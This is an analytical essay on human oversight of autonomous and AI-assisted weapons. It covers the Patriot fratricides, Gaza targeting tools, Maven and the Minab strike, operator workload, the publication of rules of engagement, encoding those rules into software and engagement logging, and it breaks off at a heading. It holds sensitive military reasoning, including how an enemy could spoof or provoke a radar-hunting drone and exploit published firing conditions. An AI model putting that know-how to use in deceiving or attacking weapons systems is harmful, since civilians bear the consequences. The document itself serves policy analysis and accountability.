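During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings on the first shootdown.

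The battery was in Kuwait, but its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. They also lacked the codes for the unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, though their equipment for the encrypted signal was working.

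At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards its base. Its identification system did not answer the encrypted signal because of a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The descent also matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria covered many missiles from around the world, and the Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

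The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification request, received no reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not concentrate on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

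Requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado, because people did approve this one. They had a minute, which is more than many proposals for human control assume, but almost everything they knew came from the equipment that had made the mistake. They also had reason to fear for their own lives. US Central Command's investigation concluded that they fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

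The problem recurred within days. Fox News reported that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing the radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military investigation found errors at two batteries, but Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

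The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* recounts that these faults were "not exactly a surprise" to the panel, which was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed them. The panel still called the Patriot a substantial success, since it appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Slower rules would have risked letting some of those missiles through.

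Operators can also wrongly reject a system's correct output. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Kahn and colleagues write, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. More human involvement would not have helped there. In December 2024 another American cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that an early volley of Houthi drones and missiles added to the crew's stress, and it describes many other problems, some of them systemic.

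### Human approval of recommended targets in Gaza

The best-known recent disputes about human approval concern decision-support systems, which recommend targets but do not fire. These disputes show how people review a machine's suggestions during a war.

In Gaza, Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers, who said reviewers often took about 20 seconds to review a person marked by Lavender before they approved an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

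The dispute is therefore about the quality of the human review, not whether the software exists. Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect", based on later reporting by the Washington Post. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

If they are right, giving the reviewers more time might not have helped much. If commanders accept the names of people who are 90% likely to be fighters, about 100 of every 1,000 approved names will be wrong. If they lower the standard to 70%, about 300 will be wrong. A reviewer who checks only that each name meets the standard will approve the wrong names too, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

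### Human approval in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven combines data from many sensors, marks possible targets on a screen and ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike them. A user chooses the target and orders the strike. DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

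A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and analysts had prepared fixed targets long before. According to CSIS, an American unit with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched, in earlier exercises, the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people working 12 hours each had handled all 1,000 targets, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's time. The real staff was probably much larger. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the gains it reports are in speed and staffing, not accuracy.

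Steven Feldstein, a former US official, is more worried. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. These warnings are compatible with Cooper's statement, since a person can make the final decision on every target without having time to examine it.

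Much of the argument concerns a missile strike on the first day that hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports put it as high as 175. An unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its full investigation.

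The role of AI in the strike is much less certain. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command would not discuss whether AI was involved. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined the possibility. The Times also reported that Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven, helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

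Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives a different account, based on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. On this account, the site was probably on a list of fixed targets American analysts had compiled over decades. The analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and public information about the school had not reached the target database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but their information was outdated and gave them little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019 and that nobody involved in the targeting saw the note.

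Human approval did not prevent the strike. If this account is correct, the reviewers had far more time than a Patriot crew but still approved the target because their information was wrong. The automated system may still have contributed if the number of targets left reviewers too busy to look for recent images, but only the unpublished investigation could establish that.

A longer record comes from Somalia, where the United States tried early versions of Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise counts against the assumption that better software with a person in charge will automatically protect civilians, though it doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm.

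### Forty drones and one operator

In the radar example, if one operator supervises forty drones and each needs three decisions an hour, the operator has to make 120 decisions an hour, with an average of 30 seconds for each.

Even this assumes that the requests arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each check takes 20 seconds, the operator is busy two thirds of the time and a request waits an average of 20 seconds before the operator looks at it. If each check takes 27 seconds, the average wait rises to about two minutes. A truck at 60 km an hour travels 2 km in that time and may be among the houses. If each check takes 30 seconds, the queue keeps growing.

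Tired or hurried operators also miss more. The earlier estimate for the 10 km by 10 km area was 0.2 false matches per flight, so an army should expect 20 in 100 flights. Suppose an attentive operator stops 80% of them and an overloaded one stops 40%. These two percentages are assumptions, since nobody has published measured rates for such a weapon.

| Situation over 100 sorties | False matches | Share the operator stops | Wrong attacks |
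|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Overloaded operator | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Attentive operator | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Overloaded operator, a quarter of the search area | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| Much better software, operator who has stopped looking closely | 2 | 40% | 1.2 |

An overloaded operator still prevents eight wrong attacks, so poor supervision is better than none if the army keeps everything else the same. But a commander who believes that the operator will catch mistakes may send the drones over a larger area or accept a looser target profile. If the number of false matches doubles to 40, the overloaded operator lets 24 wrong attacks through, more than the 20 that would have occurred originally with no operator.

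The table's last row shows how automation bias reduces the benefit of better software. If the software makes a tenth of the errors, an operator who stays attentive would let 0.4 wrong attacks through, while one who becomes complacent and stops only 40% of them would let 1.2 through. The better software is still well worth having, but the army gains less from it than tests of the drone alone would suggest.

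### The moral crumple zone

The operator's name will be on all twelve of the wrong attacks they approved. But an attentive operator would have stopped eight of them, and the officer who gave one person forty drones is largely responsible for those eight. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest person can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built it.

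An operator at a badly designed control point can be blamed for a wrong attack they had little chance of stopping. Because the log shows that the operator pressed "approve", the manufacturer can point out that the software only made a recommendation, and the commander can point out that someone checked it. Neither has to explain why the operator had only 30 seconds and a single blurred image.

The people using the system may also feel less responsible. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* argues that a computer interface can act as a moral buffer, letting people distance themselves from the harm they cause. An operator might therefore feel that the computer made the decision, even if an investigator later concludes that the operator made it.

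The Patriot inquiries do not fit Elish's pattern well. The British Board listed eight contributory factors, including the computer's criteria, the training and the missing communications, and did not single out the crew. After the loss of the Navy jet, the pilot's father said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." Careful investigators can evidently find causes other than the person who fired. But each inquiry took more than a year and had access to records and witnesses from the investigators' own side or a close ally. Foreign civilians whose relatives die in an attack can seldom count on such an investigation. The inquiries also illustrate the opposite danger, that an army spreads the blame over so many causes that nobody has to answer for any of them.

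### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of weapons each operator supervises. If a proper check takes two minutes and an operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time, they can handle 21 requests an hour, which is enough for seven drones making three requests each. Forty drones then need six operators on every shift. That removes much of the saving in personnel that makes swarms attractive, so commanders will be tempted to drop the limit when they are short of staff. Software could enforce the limit by holding back further requests and making the drones wait until an operator is free.

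A second operator helps only if they have different information from the first. If two attentive operators each stop 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the 20 false matches lead to 0.8 wrong attacks, compared with 4 with one operator. But if both look at the same blurred image, they will tend to misjudge the same trucks, and the number of wrong attacks could stay close to 4. An army would do better to give the second operator a recent photograph from another aircraft and not tell them the first operator's decision.

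Designers can also change what the operator sees. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol but no warning of how many other objects could produce it. A better display would show what else matches the target profile, how old each piece of information is and which identification checks the equipment could not make. At Minab, a warning that nobody had confirmed the building's use for several years might have prompted someone to look again. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them.

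Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people verify the machine's output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Designers could apply this by making operators record what they think the object is before the label appears, as participants did in the aircraft experiment. This takes a few seconds, which an operator has time for when the target is a parked radar but not when it is an incoming missile. Good displays also can't replace good organisation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends that designers keep to consistent principles when they upgrade a system.

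Training should include mistakes by the machine, which the Patriot crews had seen too rarely. Instructors can plant false targets in exercises, much as airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. False targets keep operators alert and show what share they catch, but a precise estimate requires many of them. If an operator catches 16 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to 71% to 87%. Planting false targets during real operations would be more realistic but much more dangerous, because an operator might dismiss a real warning as another test, or a fault might turn a fake target into a real attack.

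Operators also need to know that they can refuse. If a commander punishes refusals that turn out to be wrong, operators will soon approve everything, even if the commander praises refusals that turn out to be right. Judging a refusal by what the operator could know at the time would be fairer. Commanders can also watch the refusal rate. If planted errors make up 5% of the requests in an exercise and an operator refuses only 1% of requests, the operator is missing at least four fifths of the errors.

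Finally, designers can program a weapon to hold fire when it loses contact with its operator. A drone can fly home or keep searching until the link returns, but the enemy can then protect its radars with a jammer. An army can reasonably accept that weakness in a drone that hunts trucks near a village, since it can send another drone or a piloted aircraft later. Holding fire is much harder to justify for a Patriot battery, whose crew may die if the approaching object really is a missile. The battery in Kuwait had lost most of its contact with headquarters but could still decide to fire. A strict rule against firing without a full link would have saved the Tornado, but would also have left the crew defenceless against a real attack. For such weapons, it is better to narrow the criteria for a threat and to keep a battery away from crowded airspace until its radios arrive.

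## Publishing rules of engagement

The American crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 fired within its rules of engagement, according to the military's own investigation. The public could not have read those rules beforehand, because armies keep most such rules secret. If a government published the rules for its autonomous weapons, civilians could avoid places where the weapons attack and critics could compare each attack with the rules, but the enemy would be able to read them too.

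### What the rules contain and who writes them

American forces start from standing rules that the Secretary of Defense approves and the military last revised in 2005. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a US Army manual for military lawyers, reprints the unclassified parts. The rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against American forces or people they protect, and hostile intent as the threat of imminent force. Whether a threat is imminent depends on all the facts known at the time, and the word "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders may always defend their units against a hostile act or hostile intent. Once the government has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight.

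The radar drone would depend on such a declaration because it attacks trucks that have done nothing to it. A gun that protects a ship in peacetime would have to recognise a hostile act or hostile intent, which is much harder to program.

Commanders adapt the standing rules to each campaign. At a large headquarters, planners, lawyers and often weapons experts draft a classified appendix to the operation's orders, and the commander approves it. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* explains that as many as nine lower levels of command may then add detail before the rules are printed on the cards soldiers carry.

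International law limits what rules of engagement can permit, but governments often set much stricter rules for political reasons, such as keeping a war from spreading. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009) gives the example of a commander who bans every attack likely to cause any civilian damage, although the law would allow some of them. A government can therefore loosen its rules without breaking the law.

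The San Remo handbook lists rules that any country can choose from, with blanks to fill in. A later guide, the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, serves the same purpose. Staff writing rules for the radar drone could take the San Remo rule that permits attacks on hostile forces and fill in the 10 km by 10 km area. From the rule on identifying targets, they could choose two of the 13 means of identification, such as intercepted radio emissions and a camera image.

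The American and San Remo rules take opposite approaches to actions they do not mention. An American commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it to a higher authority. Under the San Remo system, a commander may act only in self-defence unless a rule authorises more. If a published list of rules did not mention weather radars, a weather service would have some reassurance that its radars would not be attacked under the San Remo system, but not under the American one.

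### Why armies keep the rules secret

Cole and colleagues wrote their handbook partly because officers from different countries couldn't discuss their real rules with each other. Almost all reviewers of the drafts believed rules for actual operations must stay classified. An enemy that read them would know how close it could come without drawing fire, which weapons a local commander may not use, and which attacks must wait for approval from a distant headquarters.

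Armies can't keep their rules of engagement completely secret, because thousands of soldiers have to know them. American staffs condense them into an unclassified pocket card, and the standing rules call for the lowest possible classification so that the rules reach as many American troops as possible. An army using autonomous weapons could show the weapons' rules to only a few programmers and officers, and keep them secret at least until the enemy captured a drone and read its software.

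One set of American rules did become public. In 2013 the Obama administration adopted guidance for strikes, many of them by drones, on terrorism suspects outside active war zones. It published a summary at the time and released a redacted copy of the full text in August 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued. The guidance required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be killed or injured.

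This gave the public a standard to hold the government to. In January 2015, a strike near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border killed an American and an Italian held hostage by al-Qaeda. The White House said hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of civilians at the site. The operators could follow the rule and still kill the hostages because the rule concerned what the operators believed. A rule that let a drone fire when its software calculated 99% confidence would have the same weakness.

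### American policy since 2025

In February 2025 Hegseth loosened the limits on American air strikes and raids abroad. According to The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*, the directive widened the range of people American forces could target beyond the leaders of terrorist groups. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* reported that senior officers could now attack officially designated terrorist targets without White House approval. Military leaders had complained that the old process was too slow to catch people on the move. The Pentagon issued no statement, and the public learned of the change from a CBS News report, which Hegseth confirmed with the word "Correct" on social media.

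That September, Hegseth told the country's generals and admirals that there would be no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He complained of "stupid rules of engagement" again on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) calls the remark concerning because he had already weakened posts and procedures meant to keep the military within the law. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) adds that the rules also serve to control escalation and tie each use of force to the wider strategy.

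Soldiers who must wait for permission while under fire have good reason to resent a badly written rule. But speeches don't reveal what the orders contain, and commanders may have kept strict requirements for identifying targets. The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* argues that if American forces struck the school in Minab because they mistook it for a military building, the issue is how strict their identification rules were. Since those rules are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether the crews broke a strict rule or followed a lax one.

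The Pentagon policy summarised in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* requires users of autonomous weapons to follow the secret rules. Loosening those rules can therefore widen what a drone may attack without any change to the public directive. Just Security's *Dangers of Hegseth's Warfighter Ethos* describes policies from 2026 that encourage using AI to speed up targeting. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States stayed away from a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had co-founded.

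### Three levels of publication

A government can publish some of its rules without publishing all of them.

| What it publishes | Example for the radar drone | Who could use it | What the enemy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | A commander answers for every attack | Parliaments, courts and campaigners | Almost nothing |
| Permitted targets and places | Our autonomous weapons attack only air-defence radars, and only in the border province | Civilians, aid agencies and neutral states as well | Which of its equipment is safe, and where |
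| Exact firing conditions | The radio frequencies, the required image match and the minimum distance from a school | Engineers who want to test the rule | How to avoid an attack and how to provoke one |

General principles are the easiest to publish. In a 2021 CNAS paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, proposed seven for the Pentagon to adopt. One requires anyone who authorises an attack to have enough information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know what that person knew. Another requires an investigation of every unintended engagement against noncombatants. This is more useful because people can at least ask whether an investigation took place and what it found. The principles also require commanders to set rules of engagement, but don't require them to make those rules public.

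Civilians would benefit most from knowing the permitted targets and places. If a weather service knew that drones were attacking radars in its province, it could send the army the positions and frequencies of its own radars. A neutral navy could keep its ships away. If a drone hit one anyway, the neutral government would have some reason to suspect a fault before retaliating, if it believed the published rule. The drawback is that the enemy can move equipment out of the area or rely on types that the drones don't attack.

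Exact conditions would add little for most civilians, who have no means of measuring a radar's pulse rate. They help the enemy far more.

The balance is different for weapons that guard something. An army that hunts radars wants them to stay where they are and keep transmitting, but a ship's crew wants nobody to approach. In May 2020 the US Navy warned mariners in the Gulf that it "may" regard armed vessels coming within 100 metres of its ships as a threat. It announced a precise distance because it wanted boats to turn back. Even then, it did not commit itself to treating every such boat as a threat, and officials added that the rules of engagement had not changed.

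### The radar drone under a published rule

Suppose an army announces that its drones attack only radars that are transmitting. If the software works, the owner of a milk tanker can stop worrying about the drones, but enemy radar crews also learn that they can protect themselves by switching off their radars.

Suppose there are ten radars, and eight of them would normally transmit during the flight. If the crews read the announcement, perhaps only two will, so the army loses six targets on the first raid by publishing the rule. But crews also learn from seeing other radars destroyed. In 1999 Serbian crews kept their sets switched off for much of NATO's bombing campaign because they knew that NATO aircraft carried missiles that home in on radar signals. If experience alone would reduce the number of transmitting radars to three, the army loses only one target on each later raid by publishing.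 These numbers are invented, but they show why an army loses little by publishing a rule that the enemy can easily work out.

A silent radar also can't guide missiles at aircraft, so the army gets part of what it wanted without firing. But when a lookout reports approaching aircraft, the crew may switch the radar on for half a minute, fire and switch it off again.

Parking beside a school is a worse problem. The law forbids armies to use civilians as shields, but the proportionality rule may still allow an attack on a radar parked there. Suppose the army publishes a rule that its drones never attack within 300 metres of a school. If the area contains five schools, the protected circles cover only 1.4 of its 100 square kilometres, but ten trucks would easily fit inside them. The enemy would then have a reason to park its radars near the children the rule was meant to protect.

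The army could keep the distance secret, though the enemy might work it out from which radars survive. It could also announce that no drone will attack near a school on its own, but that a person may still order a strike there. Moving radars near schools would then protect them from the drones but not from other weapons, so the enemy would have less reason to do it. Military sites are also found next to schools for ordinary reasons. Mathias Risse of Harvard notes that the school in Minab was next to a naval base.

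Publishing the exact firing conditions would let the enemy provoke attacks as well as avoid them. If the enemy knew which signal and shape the drone looks for, it could fit a cheap transmitter and a false antenna to an old truck and make the drone waste a missile. It could even fit them to a bus full of people and film the attack. For this weapon, the best compromise is probably to publish the type of target, the general area and the fact that only transmitting radars are at risk, and to keep frequencies, image criteria and distances secret.

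### Warnings that the law already requires

States already have to tell outsiders about some weapons that strike without a person choosing the target. A 1907 treaty on naval contact mines requires a state that stops monitoring its mines to notify shipowners and governments of the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken customary law by mining Nicaraguan ports without any warning. On land, the CCW's protocol on mines requires effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. It also requires armies to record where their minefields are and share the records after the fighting ends.

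At sea, a belligerent may also declare a zone that ships enter at their own risk. A 1994 manual by naval and legal experts says the belligerent should publicly announce the zone's location, extent, starting date, duration and restrictions. The San Remo handbook includes a format for such announcements.

The Falklands War showed how outsiders can misread a published limit. In 1982 Britain declared a zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands and said it would treat unauthorised ships and aircraft inside it as hostile. On 2 May a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, killing 323 people. Ministers had changed the secret rules of engagement that day to allow the attack. Britain had warned Argentina in April that it might attack threatening ships elsewhere, but many people had taken the zone to be the limit. The sinking remained controversial for decades.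 A government that publishes an area where its drones may attack should therefore specify whether they may also attack outside it.

A warning also has to reach the people it concerns. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Likewise, villagers near the front may not have the electricity or phone signal to view a map that an army posts online.

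These duties support publishing where the danger is and what kind it is, but not the exact conditions that make a weapon fire. No treaty obliges a navy to reveal which magnetic signature sets off its mines. The duties also suit weapons that stay in one place better than weapons that search for targets. A minefield still closes a strait after the enemy learns of it, and may even work better, whereas advance warning of a drone raid gives radar crews time to leave. An army could reasonably keep a permanent public warning about an automatic gun on a border, but announce a raid only in general terms or after it is over.

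### Confidence-building between rival states

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that make rivals' behaviour more predictable without requiring them to give up their weapons. States could exchange information about how they test AI systems, mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, or keep such vehicles out of certain areas. They could also sign an agreement on incidents, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent clashes between their ships and aircraft.

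None of these measures would require a state to publish its firing rules. An incidents agreement would come closest, because it would cover how autonomous craft behave when they meet. The 1972 agreement barred crews from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, but did not disclose when either navy would shoot. An agreement for robot patrol boats could require them to keep 500 metres apart and give an agreed signal before using force. Each navy would then know what to expect without seeing the other's target library.

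Rivals that exchange such rules privately reveal them to a potential enemy but not to civilians. This makes sense in peacetime, when both governments want to avoid an accidental battle. It is much less attractive during a war, and it does not help a fishing crew that meets the same patrol boat.

### Turning written rules into software

Some rules are easy to program. A computer can check whether a truck is inside the search area, whether the time limit has expired and whether the location is on a list of protected places. It can also require two means of identification to agree. Rules from many layers of command are also easy to combine, because lower commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them. The software can therefore allow only what every level permits.

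The San Remo handbook's targeting checklist has ten questions to answer before an attack may go ahead. A computer could look up the answers to three: whether the orders permit the attack, whether the target is on a restricted list and whether the rules allow damage to civilians. The others need an estimate or a judgement, such as whether destroying the target would bring a definite military advantage in the current circumstances and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. After the tenth question, the person in charge must keep watching and reassess the attack if anything changes.

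"Hostile intent" is among the hardest terms to program. Cole and colleagues define it by capability and intention and list possible signs, including aiming a weapon, flying an attack profile, switching on a targeting radar and ignoring a warning. They also insist that no checklist can settle whether intent is hostile, but a programmer has to write one. The Patriot's criteria for incoming missiles were such a checklist, and the Tornado matched them.

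The difference between American and San Remo rules also matters more for machines. The American standing rules let commanders do anything the rules don't restrict, on the understanding that rules can never replace their sound judgement. A drone has no such judgement, so its programmers should start from the San Remo principle and have it do nothing without explicit permission.

Engineers working on self-driving cars have a similar but easier task, because traffic law is public and fairly precise. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that researchers often begin with one part, such as the rules for motorways. In one approach, they rewrite the law in structured English and then in formal logic, and lawyers check that the result keeps the law's meaning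 and that any threshold the engineers have added is defensible. An army that defined "near a school" as within 300 metres would also have to justify choosing that distance over, for example, 500 metres.

Another approach uses language models, which can process rules as written. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. When someone gives an order, the software finds the three written rules that best match its wording and passes them to a language model, which proposes an action. The model then runs again with different instructions to check the proposal against the rules. For example, the system should refuse an order to send every drone and robot to the east gate, because one rule requires every gate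 to keep at least one guard.

The researchers tried four small open models on an ordinary computer. The smallest, Gemma-2B, did best, with a 100% success rate and a response time of 4.17 seconds. That is fast enough to send a robot to a gate but too slow to respond to a salvo of fast missiles.

The success rate is weak evidence that such a system could control weapons. The judge is the same model as the planner, so both may make the same mistake. The search for rules can also fail because it compares the words and spelling of an order with those of each rule, and "attack the truck beside the chapel" has no word in common with "never fire near places of worship". If that rule isn't among the three retrieved, neither the planner nor the judge receives it. A better search or a larger model would probably fix this, but not the problem with another rule in the experiment, which depends on sensors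 having confirmed hostile intent. That rule leaves the hardest judgement to whatever software interprets the sensors, and even an excellent language model can't tell from a distant image whether a driver wants to surrender.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal framework in which each AI system is registered to a person or organisation that answers for it. In the military version, a mission plan would include rules of engagement as clauses. A legal officer would review the clauses, and software would then evaluate them while the weapon operates. The translation from words to code would therefore have a named reviewer, whereas most weapons software has no publicly known one. The proposal has no test results so far, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

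### How outsiders could check the software

Publishing a rule doesn't prove that the weapon follows it. The army is unlikely to release the software, and even an honest government may not know about a programming mistake.

Before a war, a government could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its secret rule file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If it later released the file, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the rules hadn't changed since then. But this wouldn't show that a particular drone carried that file. It also wouldn't show what the recognition software treats as a "radar", which matters as much as the rule itself. Other states could learn more by inspecting the weapons, if the owner let them.

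Outsiders can also check the army's claims by counting wrecked civilian trucks. Suppose the army publishes its error rate along with its rule, and the figures imply about 20 attacks on civilian trucks in 100 flights. If aid workers find 60 such wrecks, spread across many of those flights, either the drones are breaking the rule or the army has understated the error rate. The aid workers would need access to the area and a reliable way to tell which weapon hit each truck.

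A single wreck proves much less. If a drone destroys a milk tanker, the cause may be a recognition error, a transmitter that the enemy hid on board or a secret order that overrode the published rule. Investigators could use the engagement log to tell which it was, if the drone recorded the right data and the army let them see it.

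## Recording and reviewing attacks

A good engagement log can show why the radar-hunting drone destroyed a milk tanker. If the enemy had hidden a transmitter on board, the log would show a radar signal coming from the tanker. If someone had secretly changed the drone's orders, the log would show the new operating limits and the name of the officer who approved them. If the log showed that the software had combined a signal from a real radar 2 km behind the tanker with the image of a raised pipe, the software would be at fault.

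Recorded data can also correct honest witnesses. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, members of its frightened crew remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry found from the Aegis system's data tapes that the airliner had been climbing.

### What a useful log contains

| Entry | In the radar example | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
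| Sensor data | Camera images and radio signals from before the shot | Whether a person would have seen a tanker |
| Target match and confidence | "Radar, 0.97", with the scores for other labels | How close the software came to the right answer |
| Software version | The recognition software and target library on board | Which other drones share the fault |
| Operating limits in force | Area, timer and cap on attacks, with every change | Whether the drone kept to its orders |
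| Operator's display and orders | A copy of the screen and the time of each command | What the operator could have known |
| Link status | Signal strength, delays and lost messages | Whether anyone could have stopped the attack |
| Time and place | Clock and position, with the likely error in each | Whether the drone was where its computer placed it |

The army can store at the ground station the software version, the limits set at launch and a recording of the operator's screen, so that these records survive even if the drone is lost or destroyed. The drone then has to save only what it senses, computes and does after launch.

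The system should also save its data on the trucks it rejected as targets. If thirty other civilian trucks scored just below the firing threshold, the attack on the tanker was not an isolated error, and more mistakes are likely.

Two hours of flight video, compressed to 5 megabits a second, takes up 4.5 gigabytes and fits on a memory card weighing less than a gram. Finding the important minute is harder than storing the recording. Devitt suggests that an autonomous platform's logbook could condense uneventful periods and highlight changes, such as a lost sensor, a broken link or unfamiliar surroundings. The army should still keep the full recording, because software that failed to recognise a tanker may also leave it out of the summary.

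### From the recording to a correction

A drone whose radio link carries 100 kilobits a second can send a 2-kilobyte text record of the time, position, match score and software version in less than a fifth of a second. One 200-kilobyte image would take 16 seconds, and the video of the whole flight would take 100 hours. The drone should therefore send the text before it fires, then send the image if the link holds, and carry the video back.

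Each log entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an entry has to rewrite all the later ones to hide the change. If the ground station sends its latest fingerprint every hour to an inspector outside the unit, the inspector can detect even a complete rewrite. A commander could still delete the whole log, so a missing log should trigger an inquiry. So that a captor cannot read the log, the drone can encrypt its entries with a key that cannot decrypt them, while headquarters keeps the decryption key.

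Reviewers then have to choose which attacks to examine. Suppose an army makes 200 attacks in a month and four of them are wrong. If reviewers pick 20 at random, they miss all four 65% of the time. They would do better to look for warning signs, such as a confidence score just above the threshold, a lost link or a complaint from a nearby village. But the software can also give a wrong target a high score, so reviewers need some random checks as well. They can also run every saved image through newer recognition software and look at the cases where the results differ.

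Once investigators have chosen an attack to review, they compare the weapon's log with outside evidence, including later photographs, wreckage and witness accounts. They need this evidence because a log entry of "radar, 0.97" looks the same whether the software was right or wrong.

If the software was wrong, every drone running that version has the same fault. A soldier who misidentifies a truck doesn't pass the mistake on to the rest of the army, but a software error may recur the same afternoon in another province. The commander should ground the drones or exclude roads from their search areas without waiting for the full investigation. Engineers can then correct the software, and testers can repeat the trials before the drones return to service.

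### The comparison with flight recorders

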